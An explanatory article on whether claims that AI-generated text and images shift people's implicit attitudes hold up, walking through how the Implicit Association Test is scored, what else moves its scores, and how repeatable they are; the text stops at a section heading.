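# Can we trust claims that AI systems shift people's hidden attitudes?

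## What it means to say that AI shifts hidden attitudes

In psychology, an attitude is an evaluation of a person, group, thing or idea. Researchers usually measure attitudes by asking people about them. Since the 1980s, social psychologists have also used timed computer tasks to infer attitudes that people might not state. The best known is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which dates from 1998. Now that text and image generators are widely used, some researchers give the IAT to people who have just read or seen their output. Some report that this material changes attitudes that people do not state or may not know they hold.

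The claim that seeing an image generator's pictures changes viewers' implicit gender bias could mean several things. It could mean only that viewers afterwards sort words and faces a fraction of a second faster in one arrangement than in another. It could also mean that a mental link between men and science has grown stronger, that viewers now hold a prejudice they would deny, or that they have picked up a view without noticing where it came from. Someone who reads the claim in a newspaper will probably take it to mean that viewers will treat women differently. These readings need different evidence, and an experiment that settles whether sorting speed changed may provide little evidence about how viewers will treat women.

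### The basic terms

An explicit attitude is an evaluation or belief that a person reports when asked directly. An implicit attitude is an evaluation or association that researchers think operates automatically. They infer it from an indirect measure, which is a task where they look at a person's speed or errors instead of asking for the attitude. Strictly, a link between a group and a trait, such as men and mathematics, is a stereotype and not an evaluation, but researchers measure both with the same tools.

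In the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a person uses two keys to sort words and pictures as fast as possible. In the first round, men and science might share one key while women and the arts share the other. In the second, men share a key with the arts and women share one with science. If the person is faster in the first round, researchers take the difference as a sign that the person associates science more strongly with men than with women.

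The word "implicit" is ambiguous. Laukenmann and Calanchini, in *Towards a Process-level Understanding of Correspondence among Indirect Measures*, point out that psychologists apply it to the instrument, the score, the response and the mental content behind the response, and prefer to call the task "indirect". The distinction matters because the type of task need not match the type of attitude. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* that a person can introspect during an indirect task and can answer a direct question quickly, without reflection.

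Random assignment means that chance alone decides who sees the image generator's pictures and who sees something else. The two groups then differ at the outset only by luck, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large a difference luck is likely to produce. If a study without random assignment found that heavy users of image generators show more gender bias, the reason could just as well be that biased people use image generators more.

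The effect size d expresses how far apart two groups end up. It is the difference between their averages, divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how much individuals within a group vary. Suppose participants rate on a scale from 0 to 100 how strongly they associate physics with men. Those who saw the pictures average 54, the others average 50, and the standard deviation within each group is 20:

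d = (54 − 50) / 20 = 0.2

If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 58% of the people who saw the pictures have ratings above the other group's average, compared with 50% if the pictures had no effect. An effect of that size is real but can't be seen in any one person. The capital D in the IAT literature instead refers to one person's result on the test.

### Three senses of "hidden"

An attitude can be hidden because the person is unaware of it, or because they know about it but are unwilling to report it. A person may also report an attitude freely but be unaware that it was influenced, in which case only the influence is hidden.

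The first two senses have separate histories, which Goedderz (2023) traces in a doctoral dissertation on what people know about their own automatic reactions. One line of research began in the 1980s with Fazio and colleagues, who assumed that a group or object automatically calls up an evaluation and that people with the time and motive to do so will adjust what they say about it. They saw indirect measures as a way to detect evaluations that people were unwilling to report. The other line grew out of research on how past experience can affect what people do without their recalling it. Greenwald and Banaji applied this idea to attitudes in 1995 and defined implicit attitudes as "introspectively unidentified (or inaccurately identified) traces of past experience" that shape feeling, thought and action. Later authors merged the two lines by saying that indirect measures capture what people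 are "unwilling or unable" to report. That phrase covers two different states of mind, and researchers cannot tell from a test score which one applies.

To show that people are unwilling to report an attitude, a researcher has to show that their answers change when concealment becomes pointless or less attractive. Nier did something like this in 2005 with a "bogus pipeline", a procedure that leads participants to believe that the experimenter will find out their true attitude anyway. Goedderz reports that answers to direct questions then agreed better with IAT scores. In other studies, the agreement depended on how strongly people wanted to control their prejudice. An AI study that finds a change on the IAT but none on a questionnaire would need a similar manipulation to show that participants were hiding anything.

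Showing that people are unaware of the attitude requires stricter evidence. The researcher must ask them about the same reaction that the task measures, give them a fair chance to report it, and find that they cannot.

Showing that people were unaware of an influence requires random assignment, to show that the material had an effect, and questions afterwards, to show that the people it affected did not notice, but it does not require a timed task. For example, someone who writes with an autocomplete tool may drift towards the opinion in its suggestions without ever noticing. That person's attitude is entirely explicit, even though the influence on it was hidden. Read closely, the 1995 definition fits this case rather well. Goedderz observes that the words "introspectively unidentified" arguably describe the past experience, and that many readers have taken them to describe the attitude it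 left behind.

These distinctions overlap with those Gawronski and colleagues drew in 2006 between being unaware of an attitude's source, of its content and of its impact on later behaviour. The impact is easy to overlook. An interviewer may know that they prefer male candidates and where that preference came from, but still not notice that it lowered a particular woman's score.

### Does "implicit" mean "unconscious"?

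Many researchers and journalists have used the two words interchangeably. Their main evidence is that scores on indirect measures agree poorly with what people say. A 2005 meta-analysis by Hofmann and colleagues found an average correlation of .24, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. We would expect a low correlation if people had no access to their implicit attitudes, but a low correlation doesn't prove that they have none. Goedderz lists other causes that would have the same result. People may hold back on a sensitive question, or they may weigh a first reaction against their principles and report what they think on balance. The questionnaire may measure a considered opinion while the timed task measures a like or dislike. Random error in both measures also pushes any correlation between them towards zero.

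Gawronski (2019) also points out that claims that people are unaware of an attitude often rest only on the fact that an indirect measure does not require them to be aware of it. Such a measure can also detect attitudes people know they have, just as a thermometer works whether or not a patient knows they have a fever.

Hahn and colleagues tested this more directly in 2014, in work that Goedderz describes. Students at a US university first rated how warmly they felt towards several groups. They then looked at pictures from five IATs, which compared Black, Asian and Latino people with white people, celebrities with ordinary people, and children with adults. They predicted their result on each test before taking all five. For each participant, the researchers calculated the correlation between the five predictions and the five scores. These correlations averaged .54 across four studies. The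 warmth ratings correlated with the scores at only .20, and this relation disappeared once the analysis took the predictions into account. Correlations based on five data points per person vary widely, and the typical participant did better than the average suggests. *Awareness and Calibration* (Goedderz and Hahn, 2024) gives a median of .65.

Much of the result comes from calculating the correlation within each person. A participant might predict a mild preference for white over Black people and almost none for white over Asian people, then show a strong and a moderate preference on the tests. Both predictions are too low, but they are in the right order, so the within-person correlation is still high. When Hahn and colleagues instead asked whether people who predicted more bias than others on a given test also showed more, the correlation fell to .31. So the participants knew a fair amount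 about how their own reactions to different groups compared, but much less about how those reactions compared with other people's.

Reluctance to use harsh words may explain part of that gap. Goedderz and Hahn repeated the exercise with 105 students in Cologne, using five IATs on baked goods, a topic where few people worry about their reputation. Participants predicted their own patterns of scores about as well as people had for social groups, and they were better at judging how their scores compared with other people's. People tended to call a score a "mild" preference when it concerned ethnic groups but "moderate" or "strong" when it concerned baked goods.

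The finding has held up in replications. *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024) combined 17 studies and found an average within-person relation of .44, or .56 after a statistical correction, though Hahn conducted or closely supervised all 17. Accuracy was clearly lower online (.27) than in the laboratory (.47), and lower in the general public than among students, so anyone who recruits ordinary internet users for an AI experiment should expect less self-knowledge than the original figures suggest. Researchers outside this group have found similar results. Morris and Kurdi (2023) extended the test to 57 attitude targets and a second indirect measure, and found that people predicted their own results far better than outside observers could. A conference poster by Andreychik, Conlon and colleagues (2023), *Further Evidence That People Are Aware of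 Their Implicit Attitudes*, reports accurate predictions on two other indirect measures.

The closest evidence on the claim about the image generator comes from Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*. They asked 86 people in Cologne, nearly all of them students, to predict their results on five gender IATs: mathematics or language, sports or arts, career or family, rational or emotional, and self-interest or other-interest. The average within-person relation between predictions and results was .63, higher than for ethnic groups. But a high score meant a stereotypical association on three of the tests and the reverse on the other two, so a participant who only knew which way each stereotype runs would already get much of the pattern right. Shared knowledge did predict part of the scores. Still, people's own predictions matched their scores better than randomly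 chosen other participants' predictions did, which is hard to explain if they were only reciting the culture's stereotypes.

### Looking inward or working it out

Everyone in this debate agrees that people can often predict their scores, but they disagree about how people do it. People might sense the reaction itself, or they might infer their scores from other things they know, such as their stated opinions, their past behaviour and what they have read about people like themselves. The philosopher Jules Holroyd has argued for the second explanation, saying that people become aware by observing their own conduct. *A Patchier Picture Still* replies that participants in the 2014 experiments predicted their behaviour before performing it, so they could not have observed it yet. That reply works only against a narrow version of the argument, because a person can use general self-knowledge to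 predict a first reaction to an unfamiliar task, just as someone who dislikes heights can predict a bad time on a glass bridge.

*Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined*, a preprint on eight experiments with 6,794 participants, addresses this problem by creating new attitudes, so that participants could not draw on years of knowledge about the targets. The procedure pushed their implicit and explicit attitudes in opposite directions. If people sense their implicit attitudes, their predictions should have followed those attitudes, but on average they followed the explicit ones. At the individual level, predictions and implicit scores were related at .35 among participants whose two attitudes agreed, and at a negligible .06 among those whose attitudes conflicted. An earlier version, *Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined*, reports .38 and .11 for the same comparison and concludes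 that implicit attitudes are "largely unconscious". The later version concludes more cautiously that inference may play a central role in successful predictions.

This is the best evidence against the introspective reading, and it is a reason to give the older correlations less weight. It does not fully settle the matter, because the new implicit attitudes were weak (a standardised effect of 0.22, against 0.59 for the explicit ones). Goedderz argues that an automatic reaction becomes conscious when it is strong enough and the person attends to it. If so, people could fail to sense a weak attitude they acquired minutes ago and still sense one they have had since childhood.

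Attention would also explain why people who can predict their scores are often surprised by them. Goedderz suggests that the reactions are "preconscious", meaning that people can notice them but usually don't pay attention to them. Hahn and Gawronski, in *Facing one's implicit biases*, found in six studies that predicting their scores led participants to acknowledge more bias and moved their stated preferences closer to their implicit ones. An AI experiment that makes people think hard about their reactions could therefore change their explicit attitudes even if the AI material had no effect. Researchers can separate the two effects only if the comparison group does the same exercise.

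So "implicit" is a poor synonym for "unconscious". But AI experiments test for a change in attitudes, usually a small and recent one, and there is the least evidence that people can notice changes like that in themselves. A viewer may know that the word "physicist" brings men to mind first, yet be unable to tell that seeing twenty pictures has slightly strengthened this association. A hidden shift in this sense is plausible, but researchers would still have to ask participants what they noticed, because a change in IAT scores is not evidence either way.

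### Bias in a model and bias in its users

In other research, language models themselves take IAT-like tasks, and the results are easy to mistake for findings about people. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, asked eight models to attach one of two group labels to each word in a list. In one example, GPT-4 put "boy" next to physics, astronomy, engineering, mathematics and geology, and "girl" next to English, music, arts and literature. Given eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words, it labelled all the pleasant ones "white" and all the unpleasant ones "black". Across the models, 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested appeared, although GPT-4 looked almost unbiased on standard benchmarks. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them.

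The word-pairing task uses the IAT's categories but measures which words the model pairs rather than response time. Oldenhof and colleagues gave 83 Dutch speakers an IAT on Straattaal, a Dutch street language, and gave language models the word-pairing task. Both the people and the models linked the language with migrants. The researchers stress that for a model, "implicit" describes how someone elicited the association, whereas for humans it refers to automatic rather than controlled thinking.

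Neither study exposed people to a model's output and then measured their attitudes. A model that associates physics with boys may well write stories full of male physicists, which is a good reason to test whether the stories change readers' attitudes. They might not, because readers may discount the stories, skim them, or already hold the stereotype so firmly that a few more examples add nothing. Finding out requires assigning people at random to read them.

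### Five links in the chain

Five things must be true for the claim about the image generator to hold in the sense that would worry most people. An experiment can establish the first two without establishing the third, and newspaper headline writers usually assume the fifth.

1. The score moved. After the pictures, the people who saw them score differently on the IAT from the people who did not, by more than chance would readily produce.

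2. The AI content moved it. This takes random assignment and a suitable baseline condition, for example a group that looks at the same generator's pictures of landscapes. Otherwise the cause might be the novelty of the tool or simply time at a screen. Whether it matters that a machine made the pictures is a further matter, which calls for a group that sees similar photographs.

3. The attitude moved, and not only the score. People can sort differently because they have become more careful or more practised. Different indirect measures of what looks like the same bias also disagree. Laukenmann and Calanchini gave 372 people three tasks on racial stereotypes about threat, with matched procedures, and their estimates of bias from the other two tasks did not correlate with the IAT's at all. *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures* adds a doubt from the other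 side, citing research in which race IAT scores and plain self-reports appear to reflect one and the same attitude. A shift on a single test is therefore weak evidence of a shift in something that is both real and distinct from what people would say if asked.

4. The change lasted. A test straight after the pictures may pick up only what is freshest in memory, and the same people have to take it again days or weeks later.

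5. The change affects behaviour. The viewers have to choose, judge or treat actual women and men differently from the way they would have done without the pictures, and someone has to observe them doing it.

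## How the Implicit Association Test produces a score, and what else affects it

Researchers calculate an IAT score from a person's response times. Anything that slows the person down more in one part of the test than in another can change the score, even if it has nothing to do with their associations. A change in scores therefore may not reflect a change in attitude.

### The seven blocks

In the standard version, a person sorts 190 items one at a time with a left key and a right key. The items come in seven sets, called blocks, in an order that Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, describe in detail. A test on gender and science would run like this:

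| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key | Counts towards the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | men | women | no |
| 2 | 20 | science | arts | no |
| 3 | 20 | men or science | women or arts | yes |
| 4 | 40 | men or science | women or arts | yes |
| 5 | 30 | women | men | no |
| 6 | 20 | women or science | men or arts | yes |
| 7 | 40 | women or science | men or arts | yes |

Blocks 3 and 4 use the stereotypic pairing, with men and science on the same key. Blocks 6 and 7 use the counter-stereotypic pairing. In all four, faces and words alternate, so the person switches between judging gender and judging school subjects on every trial. After a wrong key press, a red X appears and the clock keeps running until the person presses the right key. Usually, half the participants start with the counter-stereotypic pairing.

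The test only compares the two pairings, so a higher score could come from a stronger link between men and science, a weaker one between women and science, or a change in what people link with the arts. To find out which of these changed, an experimenter needs a different task.

### From response times to a D score

The present scoring method comes from Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*. They tried out many candidate methods on tens of thousands of tests that visitors had taken on a Yale University website. To score one person's test with the method in its current form:

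1. Discard Blocks 1, 2 and 5, and any other response that took longer than 10 seconds.
2. Leave the person out altogether if more than 10% of the remaining responses took less than 300 milliseconds.
3. For each error, use the time up to the corrected response. If the software records only the first key press, replace the error with the block's average time for correct responses plus a penalty, such as 600 milliseconds.
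4. Average the times in each block and take two differences, Block 6 minus Block 3 and Block 7 minus Block 4.
5. Divide each difference by the standard deviation of all the responses in the two blocks it came from.
6. Average the two results.

Suppose a person averages 700 milliseconds in the stereotypic pairing and 820 in the counter-stereotypic one, with a standard deviation of 240, and that the short blocks and the long blocks happen to give the same figures:

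D = (820 − 700) / 240 = 0.5

In practice, the two pairs of blocks give different figures. Both figures count equally in the final average, but Blocks 3 and 6 are half as long as the other pair, so each response in them counts twice as much.

The rule about fast responses removes people who press keys without looking. In a test that compared George W. Bush with Al Gore around the 2000 election, people who broke this rule made errors on 35.7% of trials, compared with 8.7% for everyone else. The score penalises errors because they are informative about people's attitudes. Strong supporters of either candidate got 12.4% of trials wrong when their favourite shared a key with unpleasant words, and 5.5% when he shared one with pleasant words. The 2003 paper compared 17 ways of handling errors on this test, and deleting them gave the poorest agreement with what people said about the candidates.

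People who respond slowly show larger differences of every kind, and dividing by the standard deviation corrects for this. Among the same strong supporters, the plain difference in milliseconds was almost six times as large for the slowest 5% as for the fastest 5%. With D, the ratio fell to 1.4.

This standard deviation describes how much one person's key presses vary, whereas the one in the effect size d describes how much people vary. If the D scores in a sample have a standard deviation of 0.4, pictures that raise the average D by 0.1 have an effect of d = 0.25. The standard deviation in D also includes the gap between the two pairings. For blocks of equal length its square is roughly

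(spread within the blocks)² + (gap)² / 4

so D levels off as the gap grows and cannot go much beyond 2 in either direction.

Researchers disagree about what a D of zero means. The test's inventors take it to mean no preference. Blanton and colleagues argued in 2015 that the neutral point on the race test is about half a standard deviation higher. If so, the usual reading overstates the share of people with a pro-white bias by about 30%. Greenwald and colleagues reject this in their best-practice paper, citing a meta-analysis of 36 studies that indirectly estimated the neutral point at −0.005. The dispute mostly doesn't affect experiments with random assignment, because the difference between two groups is the same wherever the neutral point lies.

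In 2003, Greenwald and colleagues chose D largely because it agreed best with people's stated attitudes while depending little on their overall speed. They reasoned that a better IAT score should correlate more strongly with self-reports, just as a better ruler makes height correlate more strongly with weight. This works only if the score and the self-reports correlate because both reflect associations. They considered whether D might instead pick up something else that affects self-reports, such as a wish to make a good impression, and saw no plausible reason to think so.

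### How two people can get the same D for different reasons

Psychologists who study fast decisions often describe them as gathering evidence. A person sees the word "physics", takes in information that favours one key or the other, and presses a key once there is enough. In a racing diffusion model, each key has its own running total of evidence. The totals rise unevenly, and the first to reach its threshold determines the response.

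How fast the evidence for the correct key builds up is the ease of decision. The height of the threshold is response caution. The time a person needs to take in the item beforehand and to move a finger afterwards is called non-decision time. Röhner and Lai (2021), in *A diffusion model approach for understanding the impact of 17 interventions*, explain why researchers connect associations with ease of decision in particular: it is the point where memory enters the process. With a single running total, the average response time is

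non-decision time + threshold / rate of evidence

Suppose Anna and Ben both need 300 milliseconds to see the stimulus and press the key. In the stereotypic pairing, both collect one unit of evidence every 4 milliseconds and respond at 100 units, so both average 300 + 400 = 700 milliseconds. In the counter-stereotypic pairing, Anna collects evidence more slowly, at one unit every 5.2 milliseconds, so her average rises to 300 + 520 = 820 milliseconds. Ben collects evidence as fast as before but waits for 130 units before responding, so his average also rises to 300 + 520 = 820 milliseconds. If their response times vary equally, both get a D score of 0.5, although only Anna found the counter-stereotypic pairing harder.

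Slower evidence accumulation leads to more mistakes and a higher threshold leads to fewer, so these models use accuracy as well as speed to tell the two apart.

### The study of 39 topics

In 2007, Klauer and colleagues applied a diffusion model to the IAT in *Process components of the implicit association test*. They found that people were slower to gather evidence and more cautious in the harder pairing. So researchers have known for almost two decades that caution contributes to the score, but they did not know how general this was.

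In *Challenging the Mechanism for the Implicit Association Test*, LaFollette, Rubez and colleagues (2026) fitted racing diffusion models to existing data from 115,601 people on 39 topics, from age and race to economic policy. Case Western Reserve University's *Researchers of the Department of Psychological Sciences challenge the mechanism* gives the same sample for the version in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Dolan's (2026) news report, *New study challenges the core assumption behind the world's most widely used*, gives 109,000 sessions, a difference too small to matter for the conclusions.

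The researchers found that a person's caution helps to explain their D score even after accounting for their ease of decision. The first version of *Challenging the Mechanism for the Implicit Association Test* adds that this holds after accounting for non-decision time too. The abstract reports that the additional variance is statistically significant but does not give its size, and with this many people even a trivial amount would be significant. Dolan goes further and reports that caution influences scores more than automatic associations do. That may be true, but it does not follow from the finding that caution explains some variance beyond ease of decision.

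Chicago Booth's *Are You Biased, or Just Cautious?* reports that the researchers who ran the study do not think it invalidates the IAT. They conclude that people should interpret the scores with care and that researchers need a more refined measure. They also observe that people tend to be especially cautious in the incompatible pairing (the counter-stereotypic one on a gender test), which makes them look more biased than they are.

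Whether caution makes people look more biased than they are depends on why they are cautious. Röhner and Lai point out that people want more evidence when a task is difficult. If Ben waits for more evidence because pairing women and science on one key feels awkward to him, his caution results from the association, and a score that includes it is not obviously wrong. If he waits because he doesn't want to look sexist, the score reflects his worry about appearances. A model that splits response times into ease and caution cannot distinguish between these two reasons.

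In the study by LaFollette and colleagues, caution predicted people's stated biases better than any other component did. A mere habit of working carefully seems unlikely to do that, so caution seems to carry some information about attitudes. In 2007, however, Klauer and colleagues found that only ease of decision was related to stated attitudes. The newer result has far more data behind it, but the disagreement still needs explaining. If the newer result holds up, it also weakens the argument for choosing D in 2003, because a score chosen for its agreement with self-reports may owe part of that agreement to caution.

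For an experiment, the arithmetic matters more than the interpretation. Suppose the person with a D of 0.5 becomes more careful in the counter-stereotypic pairing only, and takes 60 milliseconds longer there. The average rises from 820 to 880, the larger gap pushes the standard deviation up to about 250, and

D = (880 − 700) / 250 = 0.72

If careful responses also vary more, raising the standard deviation to 270, D is still 0.67. All of this can happen without any change in association.

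Extra caution throughout the test has a smaller effect of the same kind. If Anna raises her threshold by 30% in both pairings, her decision times rise from 400 and 520 milliseconds to 520 and 676, and the gap grows from 120 to 156. In this model the spread of decision times grows with the square root of the threshold, so her standard deviation rises less, to roughly 275 if nearly all of it comes from the decision itself, and her D becomes 0.57. General caution exaggerates any lean a person already has but barely changes a score near zero.

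### Block order and practice

People look more biased if they do the stereotypic pairing first. After 80 trials with men on the left key, they have to unlearn that rule when women move to that key, which slows them down in Blocks 6 and 7. In the data that Greenwald and colleagues analysed in 2003, the correlation between order and D was about .25 on the gender–science test. That is a difference of roughly half a standard deviation between the two orders, which is larger than the effect many experimenters hope their material will have.

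On the race test, the correlation between order and score was close to zero, probably because that version had 40 practice trials in Block 5, compared with 20 on the gender–science test. This is why the standard procedure now has 30. The standard recommendation is also to give each order to half of the people in every condition. If researchers leave the order to chance, and 60% of one group but 40% of the other start with the stereotypic pairing, an order effect as large as the one on the old gender–science test would produce a false difference of about d = 0.1.

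Practice moves scores towards zero. People get their most extreme result the first time they take an IAT, whatever its topic, and Greenwald and colleagues say that nobody fully understands why. One possibility is that beginners are slow mainly in the harder pairing. So if researchers test people, show them pictures of female physicists and test them again, they will probably find less bias even if the pictures had no effect. They can guard against this by also testing a comparison group twice, or by having everyone take a warm-up IAT.

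### Simplifying the task by recoding

A person can also do well in one pairing by finding an easier rule. In the first published IAT, one pairing had flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. People could get every answer right by sorting nice things left and nasty things right, without keeping four categories in mind. When flowers shared a key with unpleasant words, that rule no longer worked and people had to keep track of all four. Psychologists call the use of such a rule recoding. It makes one pairing faster, and the rule may have little to do with the association the researcher wants to measure.

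The materials in a test sometimes make it easy to sort by a feature other than the one being tested. Greenwald and colleagues note that if all the Asian faces are men and all the African faces are women, people can sort by gender and ignore race. In pilot tests they describe that compared Black women with Black men, participants responded as if the faces differed only in gender, since that was all they needed to look at. In stereotype tests, the usual problem is that one set of words is more pleasant than the other. Because "strong" is a nicer word than "weak", a test of whether people link men with strength can end up measuring whether they like men. Rudman and colleagues dealt with this in 2001 by including unpleasant words for strength, such as "violent", and pleasant words for weakness, such as "delicate".

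People sort unfamiliar or badly chosen items slowly, and the slowness can look like a negative attitude. If a test uses AI-generated faces, for example, and the women are harder to recognise as women than the men are as men, that difference will also affect the score.

### Faking

The person in our example could get a D of zero by slowing down to 820 milliseconds in the stereotypic pairing, but few people seem to work this out for themselves. Greenwald and colleagues reviewed studies that asked participants to fake their result without telling them how. Only one study found a statistically significant effect, and only in one of the two directions it tested. They conclude that faking is a minor worry in ordinary research, where most people are trying to press the right key.

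Röhner and Ewers found in 2016 that faking changed the caution component only when they had explained possible strategies to participants and asked them to produce low scores. Non-decision time did not change. They also acknowledge that a diffusion model cannot yet cleanly separate faking from the attitude. Analysing caution may therefore miss some people who fake their responses.

### Models that separate the processes by looking at errors

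Multinomial models are another way to take an IAT result apart. They treat each response as the end of a branching path and estimate how often people take each branch from their correct and incorrect answers. The best known is the Quad model, which Conrey and colleagues introduced in 2005. It has four parts:

- an association comes to mind (with probability A);
- the person can tell which key is correct (C);
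- the person overcomes the association when it points to the wrong key (O);
- the person guesses, and the guess is right (G).

In the counter-stereotypic pairing, the chance of a correct response is

A × C × O + (1 − A) × C + (1 − A) × (1 − C) × G

With A = 0.10, C = 0.90, O = 0.60 and G = 0.50, the chance of a correct response is 0.909, so about 9% of responses are errors. If O drops to 0.20 and the rest stay the same, errors rise to almost 13%. On the old Yale tests, an error took about half a second longer than a correct response, so the additional errors would add about 18 milliseconds to the average and 0.07 to D. The person would look more biased because they had become worse at holding back the association, even though its strength hadn't changed.

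Something like this may explain why older people have higher D scores on the race IAT than younger people. In *A tutorial on response-time extended multinomial processing tree models in social cognition*, Wilson, Hartmann and colleagues describe a 2009 study in which Gonsalkorale and colleagues applied the Quad model. The study found that older people were less able to inhibit their associations, but that the associations themselves did not differ between the age groups.

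The ReAL model, which Meissner and Rothermund published in 2013, separately estimates recoding, associations and sorting items by the labels on the screen. It requires a modified version of the test. The Quad model doesn't estimate recoding, so its estimate of associations can include the effect of a shortcut that helps people in one pairing.

These models have to estimate four probabilities from very few errors. The standard test has 120 scored trials, and at the 8.7% error rate in the Bush and Gore data, a person makes only about ten errors. Researchers can pool information across people to help with this. Newer versions of the models also use response times. Klauer and Kellen's version estimates how long each process takes, assuming that the processes happen in sequence. Heck and Erdfelder's version sorts responses into faster and slower bins without assuming that the processes happen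 in sequence. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2024) examined the reliability of multinomial estimates by looking at how stable they are within a person.

A more basic difficulty is that the models explain the same behaviour by different processes. The Quad model has no parameter for response caution, and the diffusion model has none for inhibition. If someone slows down in the counter-stereotypic pairing and makes fewer errors, a diffusion analysis will explain this by a higher threshold, while a Quad analysis can only explain it by better detection or better control. Because each analysis can measure only the processes included in its model, agreement between several models would be stronger evidence than a clean result from one.

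### What defenders of the test say

Greenwald and colleagues acknowledge in their best-practice paper that researchers have proposed many other ways to score the IAT, including the Quad and diffusion models. In their view, nobody has yet shown that any of these improves on D, though they see no reason to stop trying. They also say that the test *presumably* measures the strength of associations, and they use "implicit" to mean only that the measurement is indirect. Given that definition, the finding that caution affects D complicates their description of the test but hardly refutes it.

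The paper represents a broad but not neutral group of specialists. Of the 29 people who voted on its recommendations, 19 had a record of supporting the IAT and three of criticising it. The votes were about how to run the test and took place several years before the study of 39 topics.

Jost (2019), in *The IAT Is Dead, Long Live the IAT*, accepts some of the objections to the method. He argues that they are damning only if one expects the IAT to work like an aptitude test, a clinical diagnosis or a measurement of someone's height. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the test cannot diagnose individuals. An experiment only needs the average of one group to be comparable with the average of another. With random assignment, existing differences between participants in caution, skill at inhibition or experience with the test don't systematically bias that comparison.

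### Why this matters for AI experiments

Random assignment doesn't give this protection when the AI material itself makes people more careful. For example, if an image generator produces twenty physicists, all of them men, some viewers will notice, guess that the study is about sexism and take the IAT determined not to make a sexist mistake. If they take more care when women and science share a key, their D goes up and the pictures appear to have strengthened the stereotype. If they instead slow down in the stereotypic pairing to avoid seeming too quick, D goes down and the pictures appear to have weakened it.

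Even a minority of such viewers can raise the group's average D. Suppose a quarter of the group slow down by 60 milliseconds in the counter-stereotypic pairing, as in the example where D rose from 0.5 to 0.72, and the rest are unaffected. The group's average D rises by about 0.055. If D scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, caution alone has produced an effect of d = 0.14.

A baseline condition with pictures of landscapes would not reveal the problem, because landscapes don't prompt people to think about sexism. The researchers would have to examine speed and errors in each pairing separately, as well as the D score. A group that became slower but more accurate when women and science shared a key has probably become more careful. If the group became slower and also made more errors in that pairing, greater caution is unlikely to be the reason, and a stronger association becomes a more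 credible explanation.

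## How repeatable the scores are

A person who takes the same IAT on Monday and again on Friday will usually get two different D scores, even if nothing has happened to change their attitude. Even a large change in one person's score may therefore mean nothing, though a small change in the average of a large group can still be informative.

### Internal consistency and test-retest reliability

Internal consistency is the agreement between different parts of one test. A researcher might calculate a D score from each half of a person's responses, then check whether people who score high on one half also score high on the other. Test-retest reliability is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. For both, 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

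Greenwald and Lai (2019), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, pooled results from 166 articles on the IAT and other indirect measures. For the IAT, they had 257 estimates of internal consistency and 58 of test-retest reliability.

| Task | Internal consistency | Test-retest reliability |
|---|---|---|
| IAT | .80 | .50 |
| Brief IAT, a shorter version | .79 | .43 |
| Single-category IAT, with one group instead of two | .76 | .25 |
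| Affect Misattribution Procedure | .81 | .52 |
| Evaluative priming | .53 | .26 |

In evaluative priming, a person sees a face just before judging a word as pleasant or unpleasant, and the researcher measures whether the face speeds up or slows down that judgement. In the Affect Misattribution Procedure, the person sees a face and then judges an unfamiliar symbol, and the researcher records the judgement instead of its speed.

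Greenwald and Lai explain that internal consistency estimates how much of the variation between people is systematic on one occasion, and test-retest reliability estimates how much of it remains on the next. Very roughly, then, half of the variation in IAT scores reflects lasting differences between people, 30% reflects differences that are systematic on the day but gone by the next test, and 20% is random error. The lasting half may not all be attitude, because it also includes any stable habit that affects the score, such as a tendency to be careful in the harder pairing.

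Critics cite lower correlations. An essay on Replication Index, psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's blog, lists .4 for tests taken within a few hours, .22 to .30 for tests taken within a few days, and about .2 for two similar but not identical race IATs in one session. The .22 to .30 range comes from a 2016 study by Lai and colleagues. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini note that this study used a shortened test with 64 scored trials instead of the usual 120. A shorter test has more random error, but on the rough split above, that would lower the correlation only from .50 to about .43, so most of the drop must have another cause.

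Repeatability also depends on the test's topic. In *Improving the reliability and validity of the IAT with a dynamic model* (2023), Kvam, Irving and colleagues reanalysed data from people who had taken an IAT twice, one to two months apart. The D scores correlated at .63 on a test of how introverted people consider themselves, but only at .46 on a race test. Anyone planning an experiment with a gender–science IAT therefore needs an estimate from that test.

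If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .50 means that about one person in three scores above average on one occasion and below average on the other. At .25, it is about two in five, close to the one in two expected by chance.

### One person's score

Cummins and Hussey (2025), in *The individual‑level precision of implicit measures*, describe the usual way to turn reliability into a margin of error for one person:

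standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

Suppose the D scores in a sample have a standard deviation of 0.35 and a test-retest reliability of .50. The standard error of measurement is then 0.35 × √(1 − 0.50), or about 0.25, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 0.49. If a person scores 0.5, their usual level could be anywhere from about zero to about one. Project Implicit, the website where the public can take IATs, used to label scores above 0.15 as weak bias, above 0.35 as moderate and above 0.65 as strong. This person's usual level could fall in any of those groups or below all of them. The site has since changed its feedback, which Cummins and Hussey welcome.

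A change is harder to detect than a level because both scores contain error:

√(0.25² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.35

1.96 × 0.35 ≈ 0.69

So a person's D score has to change by about 0.69 before a researcher can distinguish the change from ordinary variation. In the earlier example, extra caution raised a D score from 0.5 to 0.72, which is too small a change to detect from one person's results.

The formula gives everyone the same margin of error, although some people respond more consistently than others. Cummins and Hussey instead drew 2,000 random samples from each person's responses and recalculated the score each time to see how much it varied. They did this for six indirect measures, including IATs from 6,902 people, and concluded that the precision of these tasks for individuals could be improved substantially. Their method only captures variation within one sitting, so it probably understates how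 much a person's score would change from one day to another.

Low reliability can also mislead anyone who selects people by their scores. Suppose a company selects people with a D of 0.9, from a population that averages 0.4, and offers them a chatbot meant to reduce bias. With a reliability of .50, their average will fall to about 0.65 on a second test even if the chatbot does nothing, because their first scores were high partly by chance. The company can rule this out only by comparing them with an untreated group selected in the same way.

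### The difference between two groups

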